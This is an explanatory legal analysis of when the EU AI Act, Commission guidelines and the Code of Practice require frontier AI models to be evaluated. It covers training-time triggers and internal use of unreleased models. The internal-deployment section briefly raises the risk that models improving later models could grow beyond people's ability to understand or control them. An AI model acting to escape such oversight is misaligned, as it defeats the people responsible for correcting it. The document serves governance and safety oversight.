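# When the EU AI Act requires the most capable AI models to be evaluated

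## What the law says about timing, and what fills the gaps

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Chapter V covers the models that such products are built on, such as large language models. The Act calls these general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different products.

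Chapter V puts extra duties on the companies behind the most capable of these models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" here). These models have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, Article 51 uses training computation as a proxy and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once that computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model later, as well as the main training run. A company may try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply the evidence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact whose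 training computation stayed below that threshold.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Of these, only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The sample excludes the United States and China, but the finding suggests that foreign practice offers little guidance on when such a duty falls due.

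### A duty without a date

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties in its first paragraph:

- (a) evaluate the model;
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies;
- (d) keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

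Under point (a), the provider must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (a) sets a standard for the evaluation and gives its aim, which is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, but it contains no date, interval or triggering event. The Act does set time limits for related duties. Providers must report incidents under point (c) "without undue delay", and under Article 52 they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will.

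A provider could argue from the text alone that one competent evaluation, at a time of its own choosing, satisfies point (a). The stated aim counts against that reading, since an evaluation that comes after the harm does little to mitigate it. Point (b) also counts against it, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. It is hard to see how a company could mitigate the risks of development if it first looked for them after development was over. But point (b) lists sources of risk without setting deadlines, so a provider could still argue that a single well-timed assessment covers all three.

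Much of the timing depends on the meaning of "placing on the market", which Article 3(9) defines as "the first making available of … a general-purpose AI model on the Union market". Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company can do this through an application programming interface (API), a software library, a direct download or a physical copy. Because only the first supply counts, a model is placed on the market once. A rule triggered by that event does not apply again at each update, unless the update legally counts as a new model.

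Placing a model on the market also helps to define who has the duties. Under Article 3(3), a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider's home country is irrelevant, though a company outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model there. This definition complicates timing because the evaluations that matter most come before release. On a literal reading, a company that has not yet placed its model on the market is not yet that model's provider, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

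### What recital 114 adds

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. Recital 114 of the AI Act contains the two timing phrases that Article 55 lacks. It says that providers should carry out the necessary model evaluations, in particular before they first place the model on the market, and that they should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", with suitable steps at every stage of the model's lifecycle.

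The first phrase specifies a moment, but the words "in particular" show that it is not the only one. The second covers a stretch of time, but it applies to risk assessment and mitigation in general and does not mention evaluation. Whether a provider must evaluate again after launch therefore depends on whether it can assess risk continuously without fresh evaluations. That seems difficult if the model changes or people put it to new uses, though the provider has a stronger argument if the model stays exactly as it was.

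*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, gives the usual view that a recital has no binding force of its own, but that judges and regulators use it when they interpret the articles. The Commission could not fine anyone for infringing recital 114. It would have to allege a breach of Article 55 and use the recital to argue what Article 55 means. That argument is strongest where an article leaves a question open, as Article 55 does on timing, and the recital answers it without contradicting the article's words. Recital 114 makes it very hard to defend a launch without any prior evaluation. It is much less help in deciding how long before launch the evaluation should take place, or how often the provider should repeat it.

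### The guidelines and the Code

The European Commission set out its reading of the Act in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so providers know in advance what position it will take. A company that reads Article 55 differently may act on that reading and contest any fine in court, but it bears the risk until the court rules.

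In paragraph 24 of its guidelines, the Commission states that providers must carry out the risk assessment and mitigation under Article 55(1) continuously throughout each model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. Paragraph 22 quotes recital 114, under which providers "are expected to" assess continuously. The Commission has therefore turned an expectation in a recital into a "must", although the guidelines do not bind providers. A company that wanted to contest the Commission's timetable would probably start with this change in wording.

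The paragraph then becomes less specific, saying that continuous assessment "may involve" a mix of ongoing measures and "more comprehensive and thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions". All of these measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. The Commission does not define a regular interval or list the key decisions. Launch is surely one, but the paragraph leaves open whether the start of wide use inside the company or the release of a stronger version also counts. It does establish a pattern of light, steady assessment with occasional thorough examinations, and it rules out relying on a single examination for the life of a model.

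The actual intervals and deadlines are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). This is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (below, "the Code"), published on 10 July 2025. It turns the duties of Article 55 into specific commitments, including a full assessment of a model's risks before launch. Signing is voluntary. Signatories recognise that the search for the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", which is a fair reason for keeping such detail out of the Act, where changing it would take new legislation.

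The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duty, whereas following the Code is good evidence of compliance but creates no legal presumption.

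The articles of the Act have the most legal force, and the recitals help to interpret them. The guidelines and the Code do not bind providers by themselves. The Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's reading of any of these texts. In daily practice, compliance teams rely on the texts in almost the reverse order, because they need dates and most of the dates are in the Code.

### What signing changes

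A signatory and a non-signatory owe the same duties under Article 55. They differ in how they prove that they have met them.

For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they keep to the Code. When it sets a fine, it may also treat commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. A signatory may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code. Under this scheme, breaking a commitment does not in itself breach the Act, but the company loses its simplest proof of compliance.

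A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance under Article 55(2), and the European Commission judges whether they are adequate. Non-signatories should submit reports to the AI Office explaining how they intend to comply, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines themselves. In the guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how these companies work and will need more detail, including on changes to their models.

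The gap analysis is only an example of what a company might submit, but it shows how the Code's schedule affects companies that haven't signed it. A non-signatory that evaluates its models less often than the Code requires will have to explain why its own schedule is good enough.

Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that, as of early 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains the evaluation commitments, so xAI has the same commitments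 on timing as OpenAI or Google.

### The dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties of Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require mitigation, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

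During the year in between, the duties were law but the Commission could not punish a breach. It insisted in the guidelines that the duties still applied. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the AI Office would presume good faith if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately. That allowance expired on 2 August 2026. The Commission also plans to take into account that external model evaluation is still a young field whose methods may at first be inconsistent, and this concession has no end date.

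The change in August 2026 affected the AI Office's formal powers more than its routine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, relays the AI Office's statement that the dialogues will continue after 2 August 2026 and may intensify. As long as the AI Office settles questions such as how often counts as "regular" in private, other companies will learn little from the answers.

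The EU has amended the AI Act since the 2025 texts were published. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the provisions that set the August 2025 and August 2027 dates for general-purpose models. The evaluation duty is therefore the same as before, and the Act still doesn't specify when evaluations must take place.

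The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the old Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it general validity across the Union. In recital 41 the legislature explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and that approving them in this way is not strictly necessary. The description of this power in paragraph 99 of the guidelines is now out of date. The amendment benefits non-signatories because the Commission has lost its most direct way to make the Code's timetable apply to everyone.

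The guidelines and the Code appear unchanged since July 2025. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no revised version. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. If the AI Office updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign again. Meanwhile, the Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories chaired by the AI Office, works on how to apply the existing measures. It discussed the safety chapter on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

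### Model M

A hypothetical model, M, helps put dates on these rules. Its provider has signed the Code. M's large pre-training run starts on 1 September 2026, lasts 90 days and uses 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold in Article 51. The run ends in late November, leaving about three months for further training and testing before M launches in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027.

M is a systemic-risk model unless its provider can rebut the presumption, which would be hard at fifty times the threshold. All the events in M's timeline fall after 2 August 2026, so neither the longer transition for older models nor the good-faith year for signatories helps its provider. Article 55 and recital 114 together yield one firm date, 1 March 2027, before which M's provider should have evaluated the model. The provider's duties during the 181 days between the start of training and that date depend on what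 the Commission counts as a model's lifecycle and on the Code.

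## A training run begins

Developers first pre-train a large language model on a very large collection of text or other data. The model learns to predict this data and acquires most of its general abilities. Developers then post-train it with rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. M's pre-training lasts 90 days, from 1 September to 29 November 2026. The Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin on 1 September, six months before anyone in the EU can buy access to it.

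### Why the lifecycle starts at pre-training

It is often hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, because developers train models on the outputs of other models, compress them and merge the weights of several into one. The European Commission therefore interprets "model" broadly in paragraph 23 of its guidelines. Whatever the provider later develops from a large pre-training run counts as the same model. In a footnote, the Commission describes a large pre-training run as the foundational one, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities.

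This explains why the Commission groups versions together, but it doesn't fully explain why the lifecycle starts with the run rather than, say, the design of the model. The Commission probably chose the run because a large pre-training run is easy to identify. It has a start date and a reserved cluster of chips, and it happens once for a whole family of versions.

Before the model's lifecycle begins, developers do smaller experimental runs to compare designs and data mixtures and to predict how the full-size model will perform. If these runs improve the final model only through what the engineers learn from them, the provider can also leave their computation out of the total it compares with the 10^25 threshold.

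Large experiments are harder to classify. If M's provider first did a trial run with one-tenth of the compute, that run would use 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. The Commission sets no upper limit on the size of an experimental run, and this one would fit the footnote's description of a large pre-training run except in its purpose. The provider could argue that the Act's definition excludes research models that never reach the market.

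### Notifying the Commission

M's provider must notify the European Commission before there is much of a model to test. The two-week period in Article 52(1) starts as soon as the provider knows that the model will meet the threshold, which can be before training begins. According to recital 112, companies plan training and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission concludes that providers should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The two weeks begin if that estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

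If M's provider finishes its estimate on the last possible day, Monday 31 August 2026, it must notify the Commission by Monday 14 September. A company that had reserved its chips in the spring would find it hard to defend finishing so late, because it could have made the estimate months earlier.

For many large language models, the calculation takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. If M has 2 trillion parameters and trains on 42 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × (2×10^12) × (4.2×10^13) ≈ 5.0×10^26 FLOP.

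The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. About 160,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would also perform 5.0×10^26 FLOP.

In its count toward the threshold, the provider must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples it discarded. It may exclude computation used for evaluations and red-teaming, so further testing doesn't push a model over the threshold.

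The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For M, the true figure could be between 3.5×10^26 and 6.5×10^26, which is above the threshold either way. The margin matters near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8×10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, although its model might really use 1.04×10^25. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to monitor their computation during and after training, and to notify it once they see that the model will exceed the threshold.

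The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to produce it. The provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example by forecasting weak benchmark results, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

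### When the duty to evaluate begins

The guidelines support two start dates for the evaluation duty. Paragraph 24, on assessment throughout the lifecycle, supports the first day of the run, which is 1 September for M. Under paragraph 27, a provider must comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment a model meets one of the conditions for classification. The same rule applies under paragraph 41 to a provider whose arguments against classification fail. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission treats that moment as the point when the model meets the compute threshold.

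The difference hardly affects M. The threshold is 2% of M's planned computation, so at a steady pace M passes it after 1.8 days, on the evening of 2 September. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP with the same start date and length would not pass it until the end of day 45, 15 October. If the duty starts with classification, that model's provider could train for more than six weeks without a legal duty to evaluate. Computation used before the run can shorten this period. If the provider had already used 5×10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data, the total would reach the threshold on day 23.

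Not all readers of the guidelines have settled on the later date. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that once a model qualifies as a general-purpose model, the obligations that cover its whole lifecycle apply from the start of its pre-training run. The summary concerns general-purpose models as a whole and doesn't address the moment of classification in paragraph 27.

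The wording of the Act favours the later date. Article 55 applies to providers of systemic-risk models, and a model doesn't belong to that class until it meets a condition in Article 51. Article 52, which covers notice, expressly includes models that *will* meet the threshold, but Article 55 doesn't. This suggests that the legislature wanted early notice without necessarily requiring early evaluation. This reading leaves aside the separate argument that the Act does not apply to models before release at all.

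However, paragraph 24 explicitly refers to the "entire lifecycle", and a provider that has already notified the Commission can hardly claim that it did not know what it was building. Reading "entire lifecycle" as the period that the assessment must cover once the model is in the class would reconcile the two paragraphs. The provider of the smaller model would then start by 15 October at the latest, but would also have to consider risks from the first half of the run, such as the theft of an early copy. This seems the better reading. A careful provider would still begin on the first day, since the Commission may take the stricter view and early tests can be cheap.

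Neither date is a good indication of what the model can do. When M crosses the threshold, the law presumes that it rivals the most advanced models, even though M has completed only 2% of its training. A test on 2 September would probably find very little. The provider needs a testing schedule that follows the growth of the model's abilities.

### Lighter-touch evaluations

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories set such a schedule themselves. In Measure 1.2 they commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations along the entire lifecycle. These are quick tests, often automated, that need not meet the quality standards the Code applies to its more thorough evaluations. Signatories run them at trigger points, which are moments they define in advance. A trigger point may depend on:

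- time, such as every four weeks;
- training compute, such as each doubling;
- the stage of development, such as the end of pre-training;
- user access, such as the first use by staff outside the research team;
- inference compute, the computation a model may use while it works on an answer;
- affordances, meaning the tools and permissions the model has.

The Code lists these six kinds of trigger, but its examples of the first four are only illustrations. A company can also use another kind of trigger.

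Depending on the results, the signatory must broaden or deepen its assessment, or go straight to the full assessment that the Code requires before launch. Information about serious incidents, or from monitoring once the model is on the market, can also trigger these steps. The Code does not set a test score that makes deeper assessment compulsory. A signatory could set its own, for example by committing to bring in biologists if the model scores above a certain mark on an automated test of laboratory knowledge.

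Providers have good reason to begin with light assessments. A full assessment takes specialists and time, and a provider that repeated one every week of a 90-day run would learn little from most of the repetitions. Half-trained models also change too quickly for a detailed result to stay useful. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk at each point, and that they need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a "leading indicators assessment" rules out some risk scenarios early.

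Cheap tests are also easier to run often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* supports scalable evaluations partly because advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing schedule tied only to large training runs would miss the improvements made without one.

Early results can change a company's plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that preliminary evidence about an unreleased model contributed to the company's decision to hold off on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations.

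Under this approach, a light test can miss a dangerous ability, and then nothing prompts the deeper test that would have found it. Providers can reduce this risk with a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next thorough assessment. The longer the gap between tests, the larger the margin must be, because the model may improve in the meantime.

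### The Framework and its deadlines

A signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk across its models. Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the signatory to confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy.

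If M's provider notifies the Commission on 14 September, it must confirm its Framework by 12 October and give the AI Office access by 19 October. The other deadline, two weeks before launch, falls on 15 February 2027, so it doesn't affect M. It matters only when a provider launches a model within six weeks of notifying the Commission, which might happen if late fine-tuning takes a smaller model over the threshold.

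Most large developers already have a Framework and only need to make sure it suits the new model, but a first-time signatory has more freedom. By the end of 12 October, M has been training for 42 days and has used about 2.3×10^26 FLOP, 23 times the threshold. The commitment to test at appropriate trigger points applies during those six weeks, but the AI Office may have no document to check the tests against until the provider confirms its Framework.

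### The triggers companies have chosen

Three signatories' published frameworks contain few triggers that would apply during pre-training, and none gives a compute figure for its lighter tests.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. The company writes that it "may from time to time" conduct lighter-touch evaluations, and that the triggers "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The first trigger cannot apply to a new model in training. The second could, but OpenAI would have to learn of the change from something other than these evaluations. "May" is also weaker than the Code's wording, in which signatories state that they "will" run these tests.

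xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, uses similar wording and lists four possible triggers:

- the release of an updated model;
- a serious incident;
- a use or integration that materially increases risk;
- a material change in the basis for judging the risks acceptable.

xAI does state that its risk management applies during the various phases of training. The only interval it gives is for the full assessment, which it will carry out at least once a year.

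When a post-training run ends, Google DeepMind examines various checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, for meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance. It looks at characteristics such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and may add light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If the gain could undermine its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable, it carries out a fuller assessment. This is the clearest trigger of the three, but Google DeepMind describes it for later versions of a model that it has already assessed, so M's first 90 days would pass without a test of this kind.

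METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that want to follow the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its testing schedule is more specific than those in the documents above. The company tests each time effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, doubles. It also tests after each post-training phase, before giving new teams access to the model, and before giving the model new tools. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation, and it leaves companies to fill in the justification for these triggers.

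An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The policy left unclear whether the three-month limit also applied during training, and a reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked about this. The policy was and remains voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for regulatory requirements.

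Under the twofold and fourfold rules, M's provider would run the following tests, assuming it runs the first at the legal threshold and effective compute grows at the same rate as raw compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share of M's run | Date in 2026 | Twofold rule | Fourfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10^25 | 2% | 2 September | test | test |
| 2×10^25 | 4% | 4 September | test | |
| 4×10^25 | 8% | 8 September | test | test |
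| 8×10^25 | 16% | 15 September | test | |
| 1.6×10^26 | 32% | 29 September | test | test |
| 3.2×10^26 | 64% | 28 October | test | |

Both rules put most of their tests early in the run, when the model is weakest. M would go untested for the last two months of pre-training under the fourfold rule, and for the last month under the twofold rule. A provider could close either gap with another test at the end of the run or a limit on the time between tests, which is a reason to combine different kinds of trigger.

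### Who checks the choice

A company hurrying to launch has an incentive to choose few triggers, or vague ones. Some evidence suggests that companies' frameworks are weak in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored several developers' frameworks and found a median of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. It also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. The low scores may partly reflect an immature field, since companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods of risk analysis. The scores also predate the 2026 documents. Still, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes the update overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

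Signatories do not have the final say on their triggers. They must justify them in the Framework, which the AI Office sees unredacted, and when they update the Framework they must record what they changed and why. The European Commission also encourages informal cooperation with the AI Office during training, so officials can object to an evaluation schedule before the model is finished. The public documents may understate what companies have promised. OpenAI's is explicitly a summary, and the full version could contain unpublished compute triggers.

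This is a real check, but it depends on how demanding the AI Office is. The Code requires "appropriate" trigger points and sets no minimum number, so officials must argue each case on its merits. Their case would be strongest where a model improves rapidly for a long time without being tested. If M's provider listed only the release of an updated model as a trigger, it would run no lighter-touch evaluation before launch. The AI Office would have that Framework by 19 October and could ask for such an evaluation during the remaining 41 days of pre-training.

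## A model is used inside the company before or without release

Companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) gathers examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before launch. OpenAI also used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 before releasing the model. Pistillo also cites several pages on internal deployment in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

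In late 2026, both companies also published research by unreleased models. An internal Claude model found a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). An internal OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

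A company's most capable models are often ones it has not released. Pistillo cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies can use these models in any department, but he singles out their use to design, train or improve later models. For instance, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has made training them more efficient. If models take over much of this work, their abilities might grow very quickly, and people might no longer be able to understand or control the resulting models. An evaluation in the last week before launch would come too late to prevent harm from months of internal use.

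Whether the EU AI Act requires a company to evaluate a model it uses internally depends on the company's plans for releasing it. If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, the question is how long before launch its duties begin. If it never releases the model, the question is whether the Act applies to the model at all. The Act doesn't expressly address internal use, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. This difference is weak evidence of what the EU intended, because California adopted its law a year later.

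### When the company plans a launch

A provider could cite two provisions to argue that it can postpone all evaluation until launch. Under Article 2(8), as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, the regulation does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose AI model.

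On a literal reading, a model in training would then not be a general-purpose model, let alone one with systemic risk. But this reading conflicts with Article 52, which required M's provider to notify the Commission months before launch. The legislature must have meant at least some duties to apply before launch.

The European Commission agrees in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the final Code. The Commission accepts Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but lists duties that explicitly or implicitly concern the development of models intended for the market: notifying the Commission, documenting training and testing, and assessing and mitigating systemic risk. For the last, it relies on Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks that may stem from a model's development.

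The Commission promised further clarification. Its guidelines a few months later included development in the model lifecycle but did not explain how this fits with Article 2(8). The two can be reconciled in at least two ways. The duty to evaluate may bind the company only from launch, although the company cannot meet it without having done the work beforehand. Or the duty may already bind the company during development. If the duty starts at launch, the Commission could fine M's provider for launching M unevaluated on 1 March 2027, but not for failing to evaluate it in January. If the duty applies during development, the Commission could act in January.

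The Commission says that assessment must be continuous throughout the lifecycle, which fits only the stricter reading. The Act supports that reading less than the Commission's wording suggests. Unlike Article 52, Article 55 does not mention models that will meet the threshold but have not yet done so, and recital 114 is compatible with either reading.

However, Article 2(8) may not cover internal use. Pistillo distinguishes research *on* a model, which the provision exempts, from research *with* the model once it is in service. An engineer who adjusts M's training is developing M, while one who asks M to write software for another project is using it. The distinction is sound, but the two activities often overlap, because a company may give staff an unfinished model partly to find out where it fails. Even then, the company would have to explain why months of ordinary work with the model do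 not count as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt.

The position is clearer for signatories of the Code, which defines "use" of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". In Measure 4.2, signatories commit to proceed with development, sale or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. This commitment therefore covers a signatory's own use, before release, of a model it plans to release. But the Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not otherwise cover, because the Code is only a means of complying with the Act's duties.

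### When the company keeps the model to itself

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) is a serious obstacle to regulating a model that never leaves the company. It applies the Act to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but only to those "placing on the market" general-purpose models. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. The legislature could have added the same words for models if it had wanted a company's own use to bring them under the Act as well. The Digital Omnibus kept this distinction, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text (2026) shows.

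Pistillo offers two ways around the obstacle. The more ambitious is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company's use of a model in its own business. The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. In the EU's deforestation regulation, a similar phrase expressly includes use in the operator's own business.

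This interpretation of the AI Act is hard to accept. People would not normally say that a company places a product on the market by keeping it, and "supply" and "providing" both suggest that someone else receives it. The deforestation regulation's definition explicitly includes a company's own use, but the AI Act's does not. Pistillo acknowledges that the broad interpretation may stretch the natural meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

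He finds a different argument more persuasive. It relies on recital 97 and has four steps:

1. A model becomes part of an AI system when the company adds components such as a user interface, tools and permissions.
2. A company that gives this system to its own staff in the EU puts the system into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union".
3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
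4. Article 2(1)(a) then applies to the model as well as the system, and the provider must comply with the duties for models, including Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk.

The claim that a model used inside the company is part of an AI system is easy to defend. The Act's Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces in full, includes a user interface among the components that turn a model into a system. To do useful work on a company's software, a model also needs access to files and permission to run programs. Pistillo accepts that the Act would not apply to a model outside any such system until the model is released. This might be the case when a researcher runs the bare model from a script, but few employees work that way.

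It is harder to say when a company puts an internal system into service. Article 3(11) refers to "first use" for the system's "intended purpose", which depends on what the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Pistillo reasons that if the provider intends internal use, internal use is the purpose. That works for a finished tool with an internal launch date, but less well when staff receive successive snapshots of an unfinished model, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. A provider could date the first use to the first snapshot, to the first one it recommended for everyday work, or to when most staff had access.

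The step from system to market is the most open to legal challenge, because it depends on a recital. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule. But he also accepts that a recital cannot depart from the articles, and he rejects a broad reading of recital 109 for that reason. That recital appears to excuse anyone who develops or uses models for scientific research. A provider could make the same objection to his use of recital 97, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, and the recital would in effect add it for models.

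The objection is weaker for a chatbot that the public can use, since the company does supply that model to others. For an internal tool, the objection is strong but not conclusive. The same recital includes an exception for some internal processes, which would have been unnecessary if internal use could never count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission also reads the recital this way, and paragraph 53 of its guidelines includes some internal uses among its examples of placing a model on the market.

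Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it could apply to a narrow internal tool while exempting the company's most powerful model, which would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk. Yet he notes that this might be consistent with the generally lighter duties for models. The definition of systemic risk also weighs against covering internal models, because it requires a significant impact on the Union market and a risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain". A model that no customer receives has no ordinary value chain. It might still cause such harm through the models it helps to build, and recital 110 includes risks from models that train other models.

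### Purely internal processes

The exception in recital 97 applies when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. In those cases, the duties for models "should in any case not apply". Pistillo mentions this passage only in a footnote, although it is the most direct answer to his argument from the same recital.

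In paragraph 53 of its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company's internal use of it affects people's rights in the Union, or is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others. A model that sorts job applications for an office in Paris would meet this test because it affects the applicants' rights. A model that the company needs to run its customer service would also meet it.

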